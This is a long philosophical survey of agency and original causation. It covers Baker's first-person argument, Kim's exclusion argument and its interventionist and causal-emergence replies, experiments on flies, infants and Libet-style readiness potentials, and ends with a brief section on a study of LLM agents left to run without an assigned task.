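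To show that the first person is irreducible, she told a story about J. Johnson, a New York millionaire. Kidnappers knock him out and leave him in Vermont, where he forgets who he is and works on a sheep farm. He reads about the missing millionaire and believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Later he wins the lottery and reads that Johnson's business has collapsed, so he believes that he himself is wealthy and that Johnson is not. Since he can hold either belief without the other, a thought about oneself as "I" is not the same as a thought about a person who happens to be oneself. Oedipus made a similar mistake when he ordered a search for the killer of Laius without knowing that he was the killer.

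Baker allowed, for the sake of argument, that computers have internal states with content, and she did not claim that they cannot think. She objected that a computer's "I" is just another name for the computer, like the "me" on a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me." She imagined a computer that answers correctly when someone asks about it by name, but answers questions about "you" as if they were about a different computer. No self-conscious person could make that mistake. A woman who says she has heartburn may be wrong about the heartburn, but not about whose it is. Baker also thought that an engineer could not program a first-person perspective, because programs follow rules and no rule specifies how much information about Johnson would lead Johnson to realise that he is Johnson.

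The point about error is less persuasive than the story. An engineer could wire a computer so that "I" always picked out the machine that produced the sentence and its records. "I" would then never refer to the wrong machine, but the computer would not obviously have gained a perspective. The point about rules may also prove too much. Nobody can state a rule that leads a child to her first thought about herself, yet children develop such thoughts, presumably through brain processes that follow physical laws.

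Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, reject the second premise. They offer explanations of actions that mention no first-person thoughts, and argue that a single successful explanation of this kind would show that such thoughts are not essential for action. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, also rejects the premise, as part of a wider argument about whether a machine's agency must belong to its designer. He prefers Davidson's account, which requires a person's wants and beliefs to cause her action in the right way. Her belief that the action will get her what she wants must be about her, but Berkich thinks she need not think of herself as "I". It may be enough for her to represent herself in the way a map represents the place where it hangs. The Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* built maps of their surroundings and chose routes around obstacles,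 which he considers a very crude version of forming an intention.

Berkich adds that Baker asks too much even of people. In Berkich's example, Thog the caveman sees a sabre-toothed tiger and runs up a tree. If he had to stop and think "I shall climb this tree", the tiger would eat him. The objection is not quite fair to Baker, who said that intentions need not be in words and followed Castañeda in treating them as dispositions. Thog does not have to rehearse anything if he already has the capacity for first-person thought. But a squirrel also runs up trees to escape, and it probably has no such capacity, which is a difficulty for Baker.

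In 1981 Baker allowed that dogs do things intentionally in some sense, but denied that they have the thoughts that "full-fledged agency" requires. She later granted them a minimal kind of agency. *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective* (2013) distinguishes a robust first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself as oneself, from a rudimentary one, which dogs and infants have. A dog that wants its bone digs where it buried the bone. It acts from its own point of view, because the world it deals with is arranged around it, but it needs no concept of itself. Baker thought the rudimentary perspective is enough for minimal agency, but that rational and moral agency need the robust one. Berkich complains that she never explained how a child gets from one perspective to the other.

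This distinction answers most of the objections but weakens the conclusion. Baker's original argument no longer shows that computers cannot act at all, only that they cannot act as people do, unless there is some other reason to deny them the rudimentary perspective. The argument also leaves the relation between agency and experience unsettled. Thinking of oneself as oneself is self-consciousness, and Baker accepted that something could be conscious without it. But her arguments about the word "I" do not establish whether something could be self-conscious without experiencing anything.

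### Reasons of one's own

O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, compares a cat with a child. The cat is stalking a pigeon when it notices a large dog, takes fright and retreats. The child is reaching for an apple when her friend protests. She hesitates, thinks it would be wrong to take the apple because it is her friend's, and decides to leave it. Both have goals, and both change course when their circumstances change. O'Brien supposes, however, that the cat does not judge that the dog is a reason to retreat or that going on would be a mistake. The child sees her friend's claim as a reason to leave the apple, and could criticise herself if she ignored it.

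O'Brien still counts both as intentional agents, but uses the child's extra abilities to define a narrower kind. Nothing in the broader kind clearly depends on experience. The cat's fear may be a feeling, but D.F.'s hand and the bacterium's tumbling suggest that a body can adjust to its circumstances without being aware of them, and a houseplant has needs that it probably does not feel. Meincke can insist that none of this amounts to pursuing a goal, but she would then have to explain what pursuit adds to self-maintaining control besides feeling, since whether feeling is necessary is the point in dispute.

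The child's case is harder to imagine without experience. A device could store the sentence "The apple is my friend's" and label it a reason against taking the apple, and the label could stop its arm. Baker would say that the device does not grasp the reason, just as a machine that prints the word "pain" does not feel pain. The security firm can act on a pair of reasons that only one of its directors fully accepts, but it needs directors who understand them. D.F. could use the angle of the slot to turn her hand but could not give it as her reason for doing so. These cases do not prove that grasping a reason requires experience, and a defender of functionalism will expect the right organisation to be enough. But while there are plausible examples of control and goal-seeking without feeling, there is no uncontroversial example of a being that grasps a reason as its own and feels nothing. Elisabeth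 asked about voluntary actions, which are more like the child's decision than the bacterium's swimming, so part of her question may still depend on the problem of experience.

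## Whether minds and whole organisms cause anything beyond their parts

When the child leaves the apple because it belongs to her friend, her thought about her friend seems to stop her hand. But signals in her nerves and muscles also stop it, and a physiologist could explain every contraction without mentioning friends or reasons. If those physical events are enough to stop her hand, the thought seems to contribute nothing. Jaegwon Kim made this worry precise in his exclusion argument.

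### Kim's argument

Applied to the woman who raises her arm to vote, the argument runs like this:

1. Her decision depends on her physical state. It could not have been different unless something physical had been different too.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so the rising of her arm has one.
3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare cases, as when two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment.
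4. Decisions are not such cases. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a brain state and a separate decision were both enough every time anybody did anything.
5. Therefore, if her decision is distinct from the physical state it depends on, it does not cause her arm to rise.

The problem remains if we claim that her decision caused only a later thought, such as relief at having voted, and not the movement of her arm. Her relief depends on the state of her brain at that time. To cause the relief, the decision would have to cause that brain state, which already has a sufficient physical cause.

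Kim responded by denying that the decision is distinct from the brain state. If a decision is whatever state plays a certain causal role, and a state of her brain plays it, then the decision is that brain state and there is only one cause. He thought this worked for beliefs and desires but not for the felt quality of experience, so he called his position physicalism "or something near enough". The usual objection is that an octopus and a person may both want food although their brains have little in common, so wanting food cannot be one kind of brain state. Kim replied that "wanting food" then covers different physical states in different species. Each creature's wants still have effects, but they may have nothing physical in common across species.

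### Software and organisms

Kim's argument applies to more than minds. When the guard robot's program finds no match for a face on its list, the robot rolls into the doorway. The voltages in its circuits are enough to turn the wheels. The program differs from those voltages, since it could run on a different kind of chip, so by Kim's reasoning the program causes nothing. A bacterium's regulation of its tumbling depends on its molecules in much the same way. The argument is therefore a problem for Davidson, who needs reasons to be causes, for O'Connor, who believes that whole persons have powers, and for the biologists who find the source of action in a cell's organisation.

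Kim thought that whole objects can cause things their parts can't cause individually. A ten-kilogram table can crush a glass that none of its atoms could crush. The table's mass is the sum of its atoms' masses, so it doesn't compete with them as a cause. A bacterium can also do what no single molecule can. But on this account organisms cause things only as large arrangements of molecules, which is less than O'Connor wants. The account doesn't show that the program causes anything either, because the program is a pattern that the arrangement of the chip happens to carry out.

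Ned Block raised a different difficulty for Kim's argument in 2003. If the causal powers of each level really belong to the level below, and physics turns out to have no lowest level, then the argument implies that nothing causes anything, which is far more than it was meant to show.

Many large-scale things depend entirely on their parts yet seem to have effects of their own. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, takes this as a reason to look for another answer. According to *Questioning, Rather Than Solving, the Problem of Higher-Level Causation*, she recognises only two strategies, which lead to what she calls Strong and Weak emergence. In Strong emergence, the whole has a power that its parts and their arrangement lack, so step 2 is false. In Weak emergence, the whole has only some of the powers of the physical state it depends on. A decision and the brain state it depends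 on are then not like two gunmen, because whatever the decision can do is part of what the brain state can do. This removes the coincidence in step 4, but we might still ask why having fewer powers should make the decision the cause.

### Scarlet and red

In 1992, Stephen Yablo answered Kim with the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. An experimenter shows her a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. By Kim's reasoning, the triangle's being red had no effect, because its being scarlet was enough to make her peck. Yablo thought its being red was the better candidate for the cause. She would also have pecked at a crimson triangle but not at a green one, so the particular shade of red made no difference.

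James Woodward reached a similar view through his theory of interventions, on which one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) turned the idea into a test, which Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, explains. One thing makes a difference to another if it meets two conditions:

- in every relevantly similar situation where the first is present, so is the second;
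- in every relevantly similar situation where the first is absent, so is the second.

In the pigeon's case, red passes both parts of the test, but scarlet fails the second because she also pecks at a crimson triangle, which is not scarlet.

The woman's decision may be related to her brain state as red is to scarlet. If a few of her neurons had fired a millisecond later, she would probably still have decided to vote and her arm would still have gone up. If she had decided to abstain, it would have stayed down. In that case, her decision made the difference, rather than the exact pattern of firing. List and Menzies show that the exclusion principle then rules out the brain state as the cause, because the decision would have had its effect even with slightly different physical details. But the test doesn't automatically favour higher levels. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet,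 the cause would be scarlet rather than red.

Biologists can apply the same test to a bacterium. In 1999 Uri Alon and his colleagues altered the amounts of the proteins that control tumbling in *Escherichia coli*, in one case to many times the normal amount. After a chemical stimulus, the cells still returned accurately to their earlier tumbling rate, but altering the proteins changed both that rate and the recovery time. The way the proteins regulate one another seems to make the difference to whether a cell recovers its earlier rate, while the amount of each protein makes a difference to what that rate is. So even within one cell, the right level of explanation depends on the effect being explained.

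List and Menzies's test oddly implies that the firing of particular neurons did not cause the woman's arm to rise. Under Woodward's looser definition, her neural state also counts as a cause, because some changes to her neurons, such as those that would change her decision, would also change what her arm did.

### Making a difference and producing an effect

Critics object that we cannot test the effects of a decision as we test those of a barometer reading. We can push the barometer's needle down while holding the air pressure fixed, but anything that changes a decision also changes the brain state it depends on. Interventionists can reply that it makes no sense to require the brain state to be held fixed. We don't conclude that a triangle's colour has no effect on pigeons just because nobody can turn the triangle from red to green while keeping it scarlet.

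Kim would probably answer that something can make a difference to an effect without producing it. If a gardener forgets to water the roses and they die, his forgetting made a difference, because they would have lived if he had remembered. But no process ran from him to the roses, and the dry soil did the damage. Similarly, Kim could accept every claim about what would have happened if the woman had decided to abstain and still insist that electrical and chemical processes moved her arm. He thought that agency needs causes that produce their effects.

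The distinction between production and difference-making does not obviously favour neurons over decisions. Jonathan Schaffer points out that muscles work partly by removing an obstacle. A nerve signal releases calcium inside the muscle fibre, the calcium shifts a protein that was blocking the sites where two kinds of filament bind, and the filaments then pull with energy the muscle had already stored. If removing an obstacle is not production, then the nerve signal didn't produce the movement either. And if Russell was right that fundamental physics contains no causes, there may be no production at that level for Kim to contrast with difference-making.

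Kim's answer is more persuasive against someone who claims that the decision supplies a force of its own, which Davidson never claimed. The looser reading of original causation requires only control, and saying that something controls an effect largely means saying which changes in it would change the effect.

### Causation from the top down

Steward claims more than this about her cat. She thinks that when an animal moves itself, the whole animal affects what its parts do, which is a case of downward causation. When the cat reaches for a bowl, many thousands of cells have to act together. A physiologist could trace each cell's activity to its neighbours, but those separate histories might make it look like a coincidence that all the cells contributed to one well-aimed reach. The cat's reaching for the bowl explains why the cells' activities fit together.

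The neuroscientist Roger Sperry compared downward causation to a wheel rolling downhill. Because it is part of the wheel, each molecule in the rim follows a looping path that it would never take alone. But the forces between each molecule and its neighbours, together with gravity and the ground, are enough to keep it on that path. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Erik Hoel (2016) complains that discussions of downward causation fail to distinguish examples like this, which concern how a whole relates to its parts, from cases where a higher level really does have more causal influence.

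Steward can avoid the objection because she denies that the physical details settle what an animal will do. If earlier events among the cat's cells leave open whether her paw moves now or a second later, then step 2 of Kim's argument is false as stated, and the cat has something to settle. Himmelreich reports that in later work Steward says the agent sustains an action as it unfolds, which is different from starting it.

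This defence needs more from physics than unpredictable cells, since a physicist can replace step 2 with the claim that earlier physical events fix the probability of each physical event. Either the cat then settles things without disturbing those probabilities, which faces Pereboom's objection about wild coincidences, or she disturbs them, and matter inside animals behaves differently from matter elsewhere. Nobody has observed such a difference, although nobody has calculated what a whole cat's cells should do.

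### The agent and her mental states

The complaint that the causal theory makes the agent disappear resembles Kim's argument. Kim asks how a decision can move an arm if neurons already do, and the critics of the causal theory ask how a person can move it if her decision already does. Himmelreich argues that the two problems have the same structure. In each, two things at different levels both seem to cause a movement, and the exclusion principle allows only one of them to do so. There are then four claims that we could give up:

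| Claim to give up | Decision and brain state | Person and mental states |
|---|---|---|
| The lower-level thing is a cause | The decision moves the arm and the exact brain state does not | The person moves her arm and her desires do not |
| They are at different levels | The decision is a brain state | The person, as an agent, is a special set of her own mental states |
| The higher-level thing is a cause | Decisions have no effects on the body | Desires move the arm and the person does not |
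| Only one of them can be a cause | Both move the arm | Both move the arm |

Velleman's theory belongs in the second row, since he looked for a mental state that could play the agent's role. Alvin Goldman chose the last option in 1970, holding that an agent and her wants can both cause what she does. Himmelreich thinks the comparison also explains why the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments. Philosophers of mind usually start from physical causes and argue that mental ones are superfluous, while Melden and other defenders of the agent start from the person and argue that her desires cannot be the cause.

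Himmelreich sketches a new defence of agent causation that uses List and Menzies's test. He suggests that the woman may be related to her desires as red is to scarlet, so that she would have raised her arm even if slightly different mental states had moved her. He admits that this depends on what an agent is and which situations count as similar.

The test seems to favour her desires as the cause. A minute earlier she was sitting in the same chair with her arm down, and if she had opposed the motion, she would still have been there but kept her arm down. Her presence therefore does not guarantee that she raises her arm, while her wanting to vote for the motion comes much closer to guaranteeing it. Himmelreich takes the cause to be the agent at the time of her acting, but that description of the cause already includes the action. The two problems are similar, but a person is not related to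 her desires in the way a decision is related to the neurons that carry it out.

### Counting bits

List and Menzies's test identifies which level makes a difference but doesn't measure how much. In 2013 Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi compared levels numerically with effective information, a measure Tononi and Olaf Sporns described in 2003. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the average amount by which knowing the first state reduces uncertainty about the next. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

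One of Hoel's examples has four states, which we can call A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, the system moves at random to A, B or C. From D, it always stays in D. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, all four are equally likely to come next, so before she looks at her own choice she is uncertain by log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she knows that she chose A, B or C, three outcomes remain equally likely and she is uncertain by log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If she knows that she chose D, she is certain. The effective information is therefore:

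2 − (¾ × 1.58 + ¼ × 0) ≈ 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

Now suppose she treats A, B and C as a single state. There are two states, each of which always leads to itself. If she sets each half the time, she starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing her choice removes all of it:

1 − 0 = 1 bit

The coarser description leaves out detail but carries more information about what follows from what. Hoel calls this causal emergence and has compared it to error correction, which lets a phone work over a noisy connection by encoding the signal so that noise cannot easily spoil it.

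Causal emergence can occur in a deterministic system. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates in which each state determines the next, but many states lead to the same next state. Its effective information is 2.43 bits when described gate by gate and 3 bits in the best coarser description. A determinist could therefore accept causal emergence, but not Steward's downward causation.

According to the review *Emergence* (2025), Brennan Klein and his colleagues applied the measure to networks of interacting proteins from more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. This suggests that a coarser description of the proteins is more useful for some organisms than for others, but it doesn't show that the organisms themselves cause anything.

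### Which interventions to count

The gain from 0.81 bits to 1 bit depends on a change in the interventions. In the four-state description, the experimenter chooses D a quarter of the time. In the two-state description, she chooses it half the time. If we use the same interventions for both descriptions, the gain disappears:

| How often she sets A, B, C and D | Four states | Two states |
|---|---|---|
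| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the 0.81 in the first row with the 1 in the second. If the interventions are held fixed, grouping states can never increase this kind of information. A reductionist can therefore say that the detailed description already contained the full bit, and that the experimenter only had to try D more often.

Hoel acknowledges that a coarser model changes the distribution of interventions, and regards this change as the source of the model's advantage. He suggests that the interventions some systems undergo in nature may follow a pattern that suits a coarse description. In *Causal Geometry* (2020), Hoel and Pavel Chvykov make the best causal model of a system depend on how well the system's behaviour matches the possible interventions. For a bacterium, these might be the changes in sugar that it normally meets. We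 would then need to know about the bacterium's surroundings as well as its organisation to say at which level it has most influence.

We cannot avoid the choice by using the frequencies with which states occur naturally. Comolatti and Hoel point out in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) that this gives up what we gain by intervening rather than just watching. If the four-state system starts in D, it stays there forever, so someone who only watches will never learn what A does.

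Another problem is that Hoel defines an intervention on a group as an equal mixture of interventions on its members, even when those members have different effects. Suppose one key on a panel opens a door and another locks it. The grouped intervention "pressing a key" would open the door half the time, which doesn't describe what either key does.

### Hoel's revision

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces effective information with a measure based on two features that Hoel finds in many measures of causation, sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the extent that its effect reliably follows, and necessary to the extent that nothing else would have led to that effect. One version of the new measure adds a score for how predictable the effects are to a score for how distinct they are from one another, then subtracts 1, giving a result between 0 and 1. The four-state system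 scores about 0.41 when its states are treated separately and 1 when they are grouped, a gain of 0.59.

Hoel says this gain does not depend on a special choice of interventions, and he is right about the four-state system. The score rises from 0.41 to 0.81 if the experimenter uses the frequencies in the first row of the table for both descriptions, and from 0.5 to 1 with those in the second row. But the number of bits is the same in both descriptions. The score rises because this version in effect divides the bits by the maximum that a system with that many states could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two.

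The new measure therefore gives a description a higher score for leaving out details that make no difference, much as Yablo preferred red to scarlet as the cause. This is a sensible thing to measure, and Hoel has defined it precisely. But Kim could again reply that a better match between cause and effect is not an additional causal influence.

Hoel also changed his view of exclusion. His earlier theory picked out one scale as having the most causal power, which could exclude the microscopic level altogether. He now holds that several scales each contribute a share of a system's causal workings, and he compares any single scale, even the microscopic one, to a flat slice of a solid object. If these shares add up, higher levels don't duplicate the causal contributions of lower ones, and such duplication is what step 3 of Kim's argument was meant to rule out.

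Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argued against the earlier theory that a gain in effective information is a gain in explanation, because any intervention on the large scale is also one on the small scale, and in a coarser description "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, similarly finds little in Hoel's argument that an orthodox reductionist would reject. But a coarse description is not always better, and which one works best depends partly on how the system behaves. Dewhurst accepts this and calls the patterns real, but denies that they have new powers.

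Hoel grants that causal emergence would vanish if every microscopic state led to exactly one later state and no two states led to the same one. Newton's laws usually meet both conditions for an isolated system, and so do the laws of quantum theory between measurements. Hoel replies that such a description would have to cover the whole universe, so nobody could intervene from outside and it would contain no causes. This is a fair defence of the causes scientists study, since they never work with the whole universe. It also means that the higher level's advantage comes partly from what we leave out of the lower-level description.

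### What would settle the dispute

Steward and O'Connor disagree with Kim partly about facts. If physicists could correctly predict the movements of every molecule in an animal from the laws that hold elsewhere, that would rule out a whole with extra powers. If the predictions kept failing in the same way, and better measurements did not help, Kim would have to give up step 2. Nobody is close to either result. Biologists mapped nearly all the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, and they still can't predict everything the worm will do. But the map leaves out how strong the connections are and how chemicals in the worm's body alter them, so this failure is not evidence for downward causation.

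The interventionists' claim is easier to test. They expect that different patterns of neural activity can carry out the same decision and lead to the same behaviour. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and her colleagues reported that the activity of individual neurons in part of the mouse brain changed greatly over several weeks, while the mice kept performing the same task in a virtual maze. A stronger test would be to replace one such pattern with another while a mouse was deciding to turn left. If the mouse still turned left, the shared decision would have made the difference, like the redness of the triangle. If it turned right or stopped, the details of the neural pattern, which the interventionists wanted to ignore, would have mattered.

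Kim could accept that result and still deny that the decision produced the turn, because an experiment that shows what depends on what cannot settle whether agency requires more than dependence. To defend his stricter requirement, he would have to give an account of production that neurons satisfy and decisions don't, and then show that an agent needs production in that sense. If neurons don't meet the requirement either, it gives us no reason to think that they move the woman's arm and her decision doesn't.

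## Experiments on behaviour that nothing outside prompts

If an animal only ever responded to what had just happened to it, we would have little reason to call it the source of its behaviour. Biologists can test this by removing anything that might prompt the animal and recording what it does. If it still moves, and its movements have a pattern that its surroundings lack, then something inside it is shaping them. This result supports original causation in the looser sense of control by the thing's own organisation, but not in the strict sense, because earlier events inside the animal may have determined every movement.

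### Flies in a white drum

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued fruit flies to copper hooks and held each one in the middle of a drum 58 mm across. A tethered fly still beats its wings and tries to turn, and a meter recorded how hard it tried. Thirteen flies faced a plain white, evenly lit wall, and nothing they did changed what they saw. Another thirteen could rotate a wall with one black stripe by trying to turn, and a third group of thirteen could rotate an evenly patterned wall. Each flight lasted thirty minutes.

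Even the flies with nothing to look at made sudden turns. Many neuroscientists would attribute these turns to noise in a brain that otherwise converts inputs into outputs. If they are right, a random process should produce similar gaps between turns, so Maye and colleagues compared the flies with several such processes. In the simplest, a Poisson process, a turn is equally likely at every moment. The flies had too many long gaps for that. A Cox process, whose rate itself varies at random, also produces many long gaps, but their order doesn't matter. Shuffling the flies' gaps removed a statistical structure found in the original sequences, so the length of a gap seems to have depended partly on earlier ones. A more elaborate chain of random processes showed some of this dependence, but less than the flies did.

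The team also used part of each record to predict the rest. Nonlinear models, in which an effect need not be proportional to its cause, predicted better than linear ones. The advantage was slight for the gaps between turns and greater for the full record of turning force. A simulation with three connected nonlinear units produced the same signature only when the team tuned it to be unstable, and then its output no longer looked like a fly's. The team had ruled out several kinds of noise but did not have a working model of what makes a fly turn.

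Maye and colleagues concluded that flies have an internal "initiator" of behaviour and that spontaneity is therefore a biological trait. They call the behaviour indeterministic, meaning that nobody could predict it exactly. They accept that the processes behind it may still be deterministic, since tiny differences in an unstable system soon become large ones, which is also why the weather is hard to predict. So the experiment gives no reason to think that a fly is, on the strict reading, the source of its turns.

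The weather also shows that unstable internal dynamics are not enough for the looser reading, because nothing in a storm regulates how variable it is. Maye and colleagues think flies do regulate their own variability. They note that a male house fly follows a female's turns with a delay of about 30 milliseconds, and could catch her more easily if he could predict them. They also cite an experiment in which inhibiting neurons in the ellipsoid body, part of the fly's brain, changed the statistical pattern of its walking. If particular circuits control how variable a fly's movements are, the variability is part of how the fly is organised and not just a fault. Maye and colleagues had not yet found the circuit behind the turns in the drum.

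### Babies and a mobile

The flies facing the white wall could not affect anything they saw. In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) studied how babies discover that they can affect what they see. They placed sixteen babies, three to four months old, under a mobile and tracked their feet with cameras. The mobile stayed still for up to two minutes, and then an experimenter turned it regardless of what the baby was doing. Next, the team tied one of the baby's feet to the mobile with ribbons for up to six minutes, so that kicking turned the mobile and harder kicks turned it faster. Finally, they untied the ribbons, and the mobile stayed still again.

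The babies' foot movement fell by 34 per cent when the experimenter moved the mobile, although the traditional explanation is that the moving mobile is a reward that makes babies kick more. With the ribbons attached, foot movement rose from 6.4 metres in the first minute to 10.1 metres in each baby's most active minute. After the team untied the ribbons, the babies kept moving their feet at about 10.3 metres a minute, which Sloan and colleagues interpret as an attempt to get the mobile going again.

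These averages are weaker evidence than they look. A baby will usually move more in its most active minute than in its first, even if its movement only fluctuates. The babies moved about 6.1 metres a minute while the experimenter controlled the mobile. If that was 34 per cent below their starting rate, they began at roughly 9 metres a minute. After the ribbons came off, they may largely have returned to moving as they did before the mobile first turned.

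Among the babies whose movement increased most, the sharpest rise came early for some, midway for others and late for the rest. One boy at first moved for about three seconds at a time and froze for about three and a half, usually until the mobile stopped. After a quiet spell, he suddenly began to kick almost continuously about 95 seconds into the tethered phase. Sloan and colleagues argue that such pauses are informative, because a baby who never stopped kicking could not rule out that something else was turning the mobile. Pausing is in effect an intervention, and a baby who sees the mobile stop when he does has better evidence that he was moving it.

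Sloan and colleagues describe the sudden change as the emergence of "conscious agency" and compare it to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Fluctuations in physical systems usually grow just before such a transition. They grew in some of the babies but shrank in this boy. The team also had no separate measure of consciousness. A simple learning program might also alternate between moving and stopping, then move more once it had detected the connection. The babies were already moving before anyone attached a ribbon, so the experiment is better evidence of how they learn what they control than of how they came to be able to act.

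### Libet's clock

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared adults' reports of when they decided to move with the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in the brain's electrical activity that researchers in the 1960s had found before voluntary movements. The experimenters recruited six students and had usable data from five. The students watched a spot of light that circled a screen every 2.56 seconds. After one full circle, they flexed a wrist or the fingers whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. In most sessions, the experimenters also told them to "let the urge to act appear on its own".

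The readiness potential is too faint to measure reliably in a single movement, so the team averaged the recordings from forty at a time. When the students reported no planning, the order of events was roughly this:

| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins | 550 milliseconds |
| Student reports wanting to move | 200 milliseconds |

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. The students reported their movements as happening about 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and weak pulses to the skin as happening about 47 milliseconds too early. These errors are too small to explain the gap of 350 milliseconds.

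It is less clear what began so early. *The performance of mind* points out that the students had already agreed to move at some point, so only their awareness of exactly when they would move may have come late. On Davidson's theory, they moved because they wanted to do what the experimenters had asked, and they had that desire before the spot began to circle.

The order of events also does not settle whether the students were the source of their movements. On the looser reading, brain activity that precedes awareness still belongs to the person's own organisation. On the strict reading, it matters whether something earlier had settled that the movement would occur, and we cannot learn that from timing alone. Chisholm could even say that a student caused the first event in the series, since he never required people to be aware of the brain events they cause. The results are most troublesome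 for the view that an action must begin with a conscious decision to do it at that moment.

### Noise that reaches a threshold

Libet's argument assumes that the start of the readiness potential is the start of something that leads to the movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, proposed that it may be largely a product of averaging. In their model, a quantity *x* stands for activity in the parts of the brain that prepare movements, and the person moves shortly after *x* reaches a threshold. In each small interval of time Δ*t*, it changes by:

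(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak, which drains *x* faster as *x* rises. The last term is noise: *ξ* is a new random number at each step, and *c* sets the size of the noise. The push brings *x* close to the threshold, and a chance fluctuation usually carries it across.

Averaging then produces a slow build-up. Suppose we record the water level at a harbour wall and keep only the ten seconds before each wave that reaches a certain mark. The average of these recordings will rise toward the end, even though nothing unusual was happening when the ten seconds began. Libet's team likewise kept only the stretches of brain activity that ended in a movement. According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, the decision in Schurger's model comes about 150 milliseconds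 before the action, close to when Libet's students reported wanting to move.

Schurger and colleagues tested a prediction of the model in a second experiment. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes it, people pressed a button sometimes at will and sometimes in response to a sound that they could not anticipate. If *x* happened to be near the threshold when the sound came, they should respond faster. So a slow negative shift should precede the fastest responses, beginning well before the sound, and it did. This early shift could not have been preparation for the sound, because people did not know it was coming.

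Noise may not be the whole explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people skip a long wait for a target whenever they chose, and compared these skips with instructed ones. Brain activity became more uniform from trial to trial before the self-initiated skips, which suggests that something more consistent than unregulated noise precedes them. *Probing for intentions* still describes the meaning of the readiness potential as contested.

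Broad asked why a person acts at one moment and not another. If Schurger is right, the answer, at least for movements like these, is that a fluctuation reached the threshold at that moment. This is not original causation on the strict reading, because "noise" in such a model covers whatever the model leaves out, including fluctuations that may have causes of their own. Even if some fluctuations had no determining cause, the person would not control them. But she does control whether to take part and which movement to make, and leaves only the timing to chance, as people do when they toss a coin to decide who goes first.

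### Choices with something at stake

It is strange to study a person's control over her actions through wrist movements whose timing doesn't matter. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices with ones that had consequences. They showed people pairs of charities and analysed data from eighteen participants. In some blocks, people pressed a key to choose which charity should receive $1,000. In others, each charity got $500 whichever key they pressed. Participants saw the same kind of display and made the same movements in both.

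| | Choices with consequences | Arbitrary choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 seconds | 0.99 seconds |
| Agreement with the person's earlier ratings of the charities | 91 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Readiness potential | None clearly detected | Clear |

Failing to detect a signal doesn't prove that it is absent, and Maoz and colleagues' first statistical test of its absence was inconclusive. A test with a different baseline gave moderate evidence that it was absent. The difference in response times probably doesn't explain the contrast, which remained when they compared each person's faster choices that mattered with their slower arbitrary ones. A later signal, tied to moving one hand or the other, was the same in both conditions. The researchers suggest that people's values drive the choices that matter, while accumulated noise drives the arbitrary ones.

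If so, we cannot extend Libet's conclusion to the decisions for which we praise and blame people. Maoz and colleagues claim no more than this. They did not measure when people became aware of deciding, and they assume that some brain activity precedes every choice. These choices also had an outside prompt, the names on the screen.

For the looser reading of original causation, the most important result is how often people's choices agreed with their earlier ratings. Agreement reached 99 per cent when a person had rated the two charities very differently. People's preferences controlled their choices when the outcome mattered, but had little effect otherwise. This also made those choices predictable, which may trouble anyone who holds the strict reading. If we look for agency only where nothing earlier seems to settle the outcome, we will study the choices that depend least on a person's reasons.

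### Programs with no assigned task

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers call it an "agent" once they have connected it to tools and set it to run repeatedly, but they don't mean that it can act in the sense that concerns philosophers. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six such models three times each with the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run had ten cycles, and the text from one cycle became part of the input to the next. The models could store notes and send messages to a human operator.

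Szeider sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns. In seven, the model set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 produced a variation on an algorithm inspired by ant trails, wrote code for it that it could not run, and listed four errors in the code. In four runs, the model proposed experiments on itself. In one of these, Google's Gemini predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. In the remaining seven, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature. Every run of the two OpenAI models produced a project and every run of Anthropic's Opus produced philosophy, while xAI's Grok produced each pattern once.

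The set-up prompted more of this activity than the phrase "left alone" suggests. A language model produces nothing until another program calls it, and Szeider's program called each model again as soon as it had finished. The instructions also described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose something to explore. The operator answered questions, sometimes with substantial suggestions. He gave Gemini examples of emergence when it asked for them, and one run of Opus wrote about how finitude creates meaning after he remarked that he was mortal. Libet also instructed his students to be spontaneous, but the flies and babies moved without instructions.

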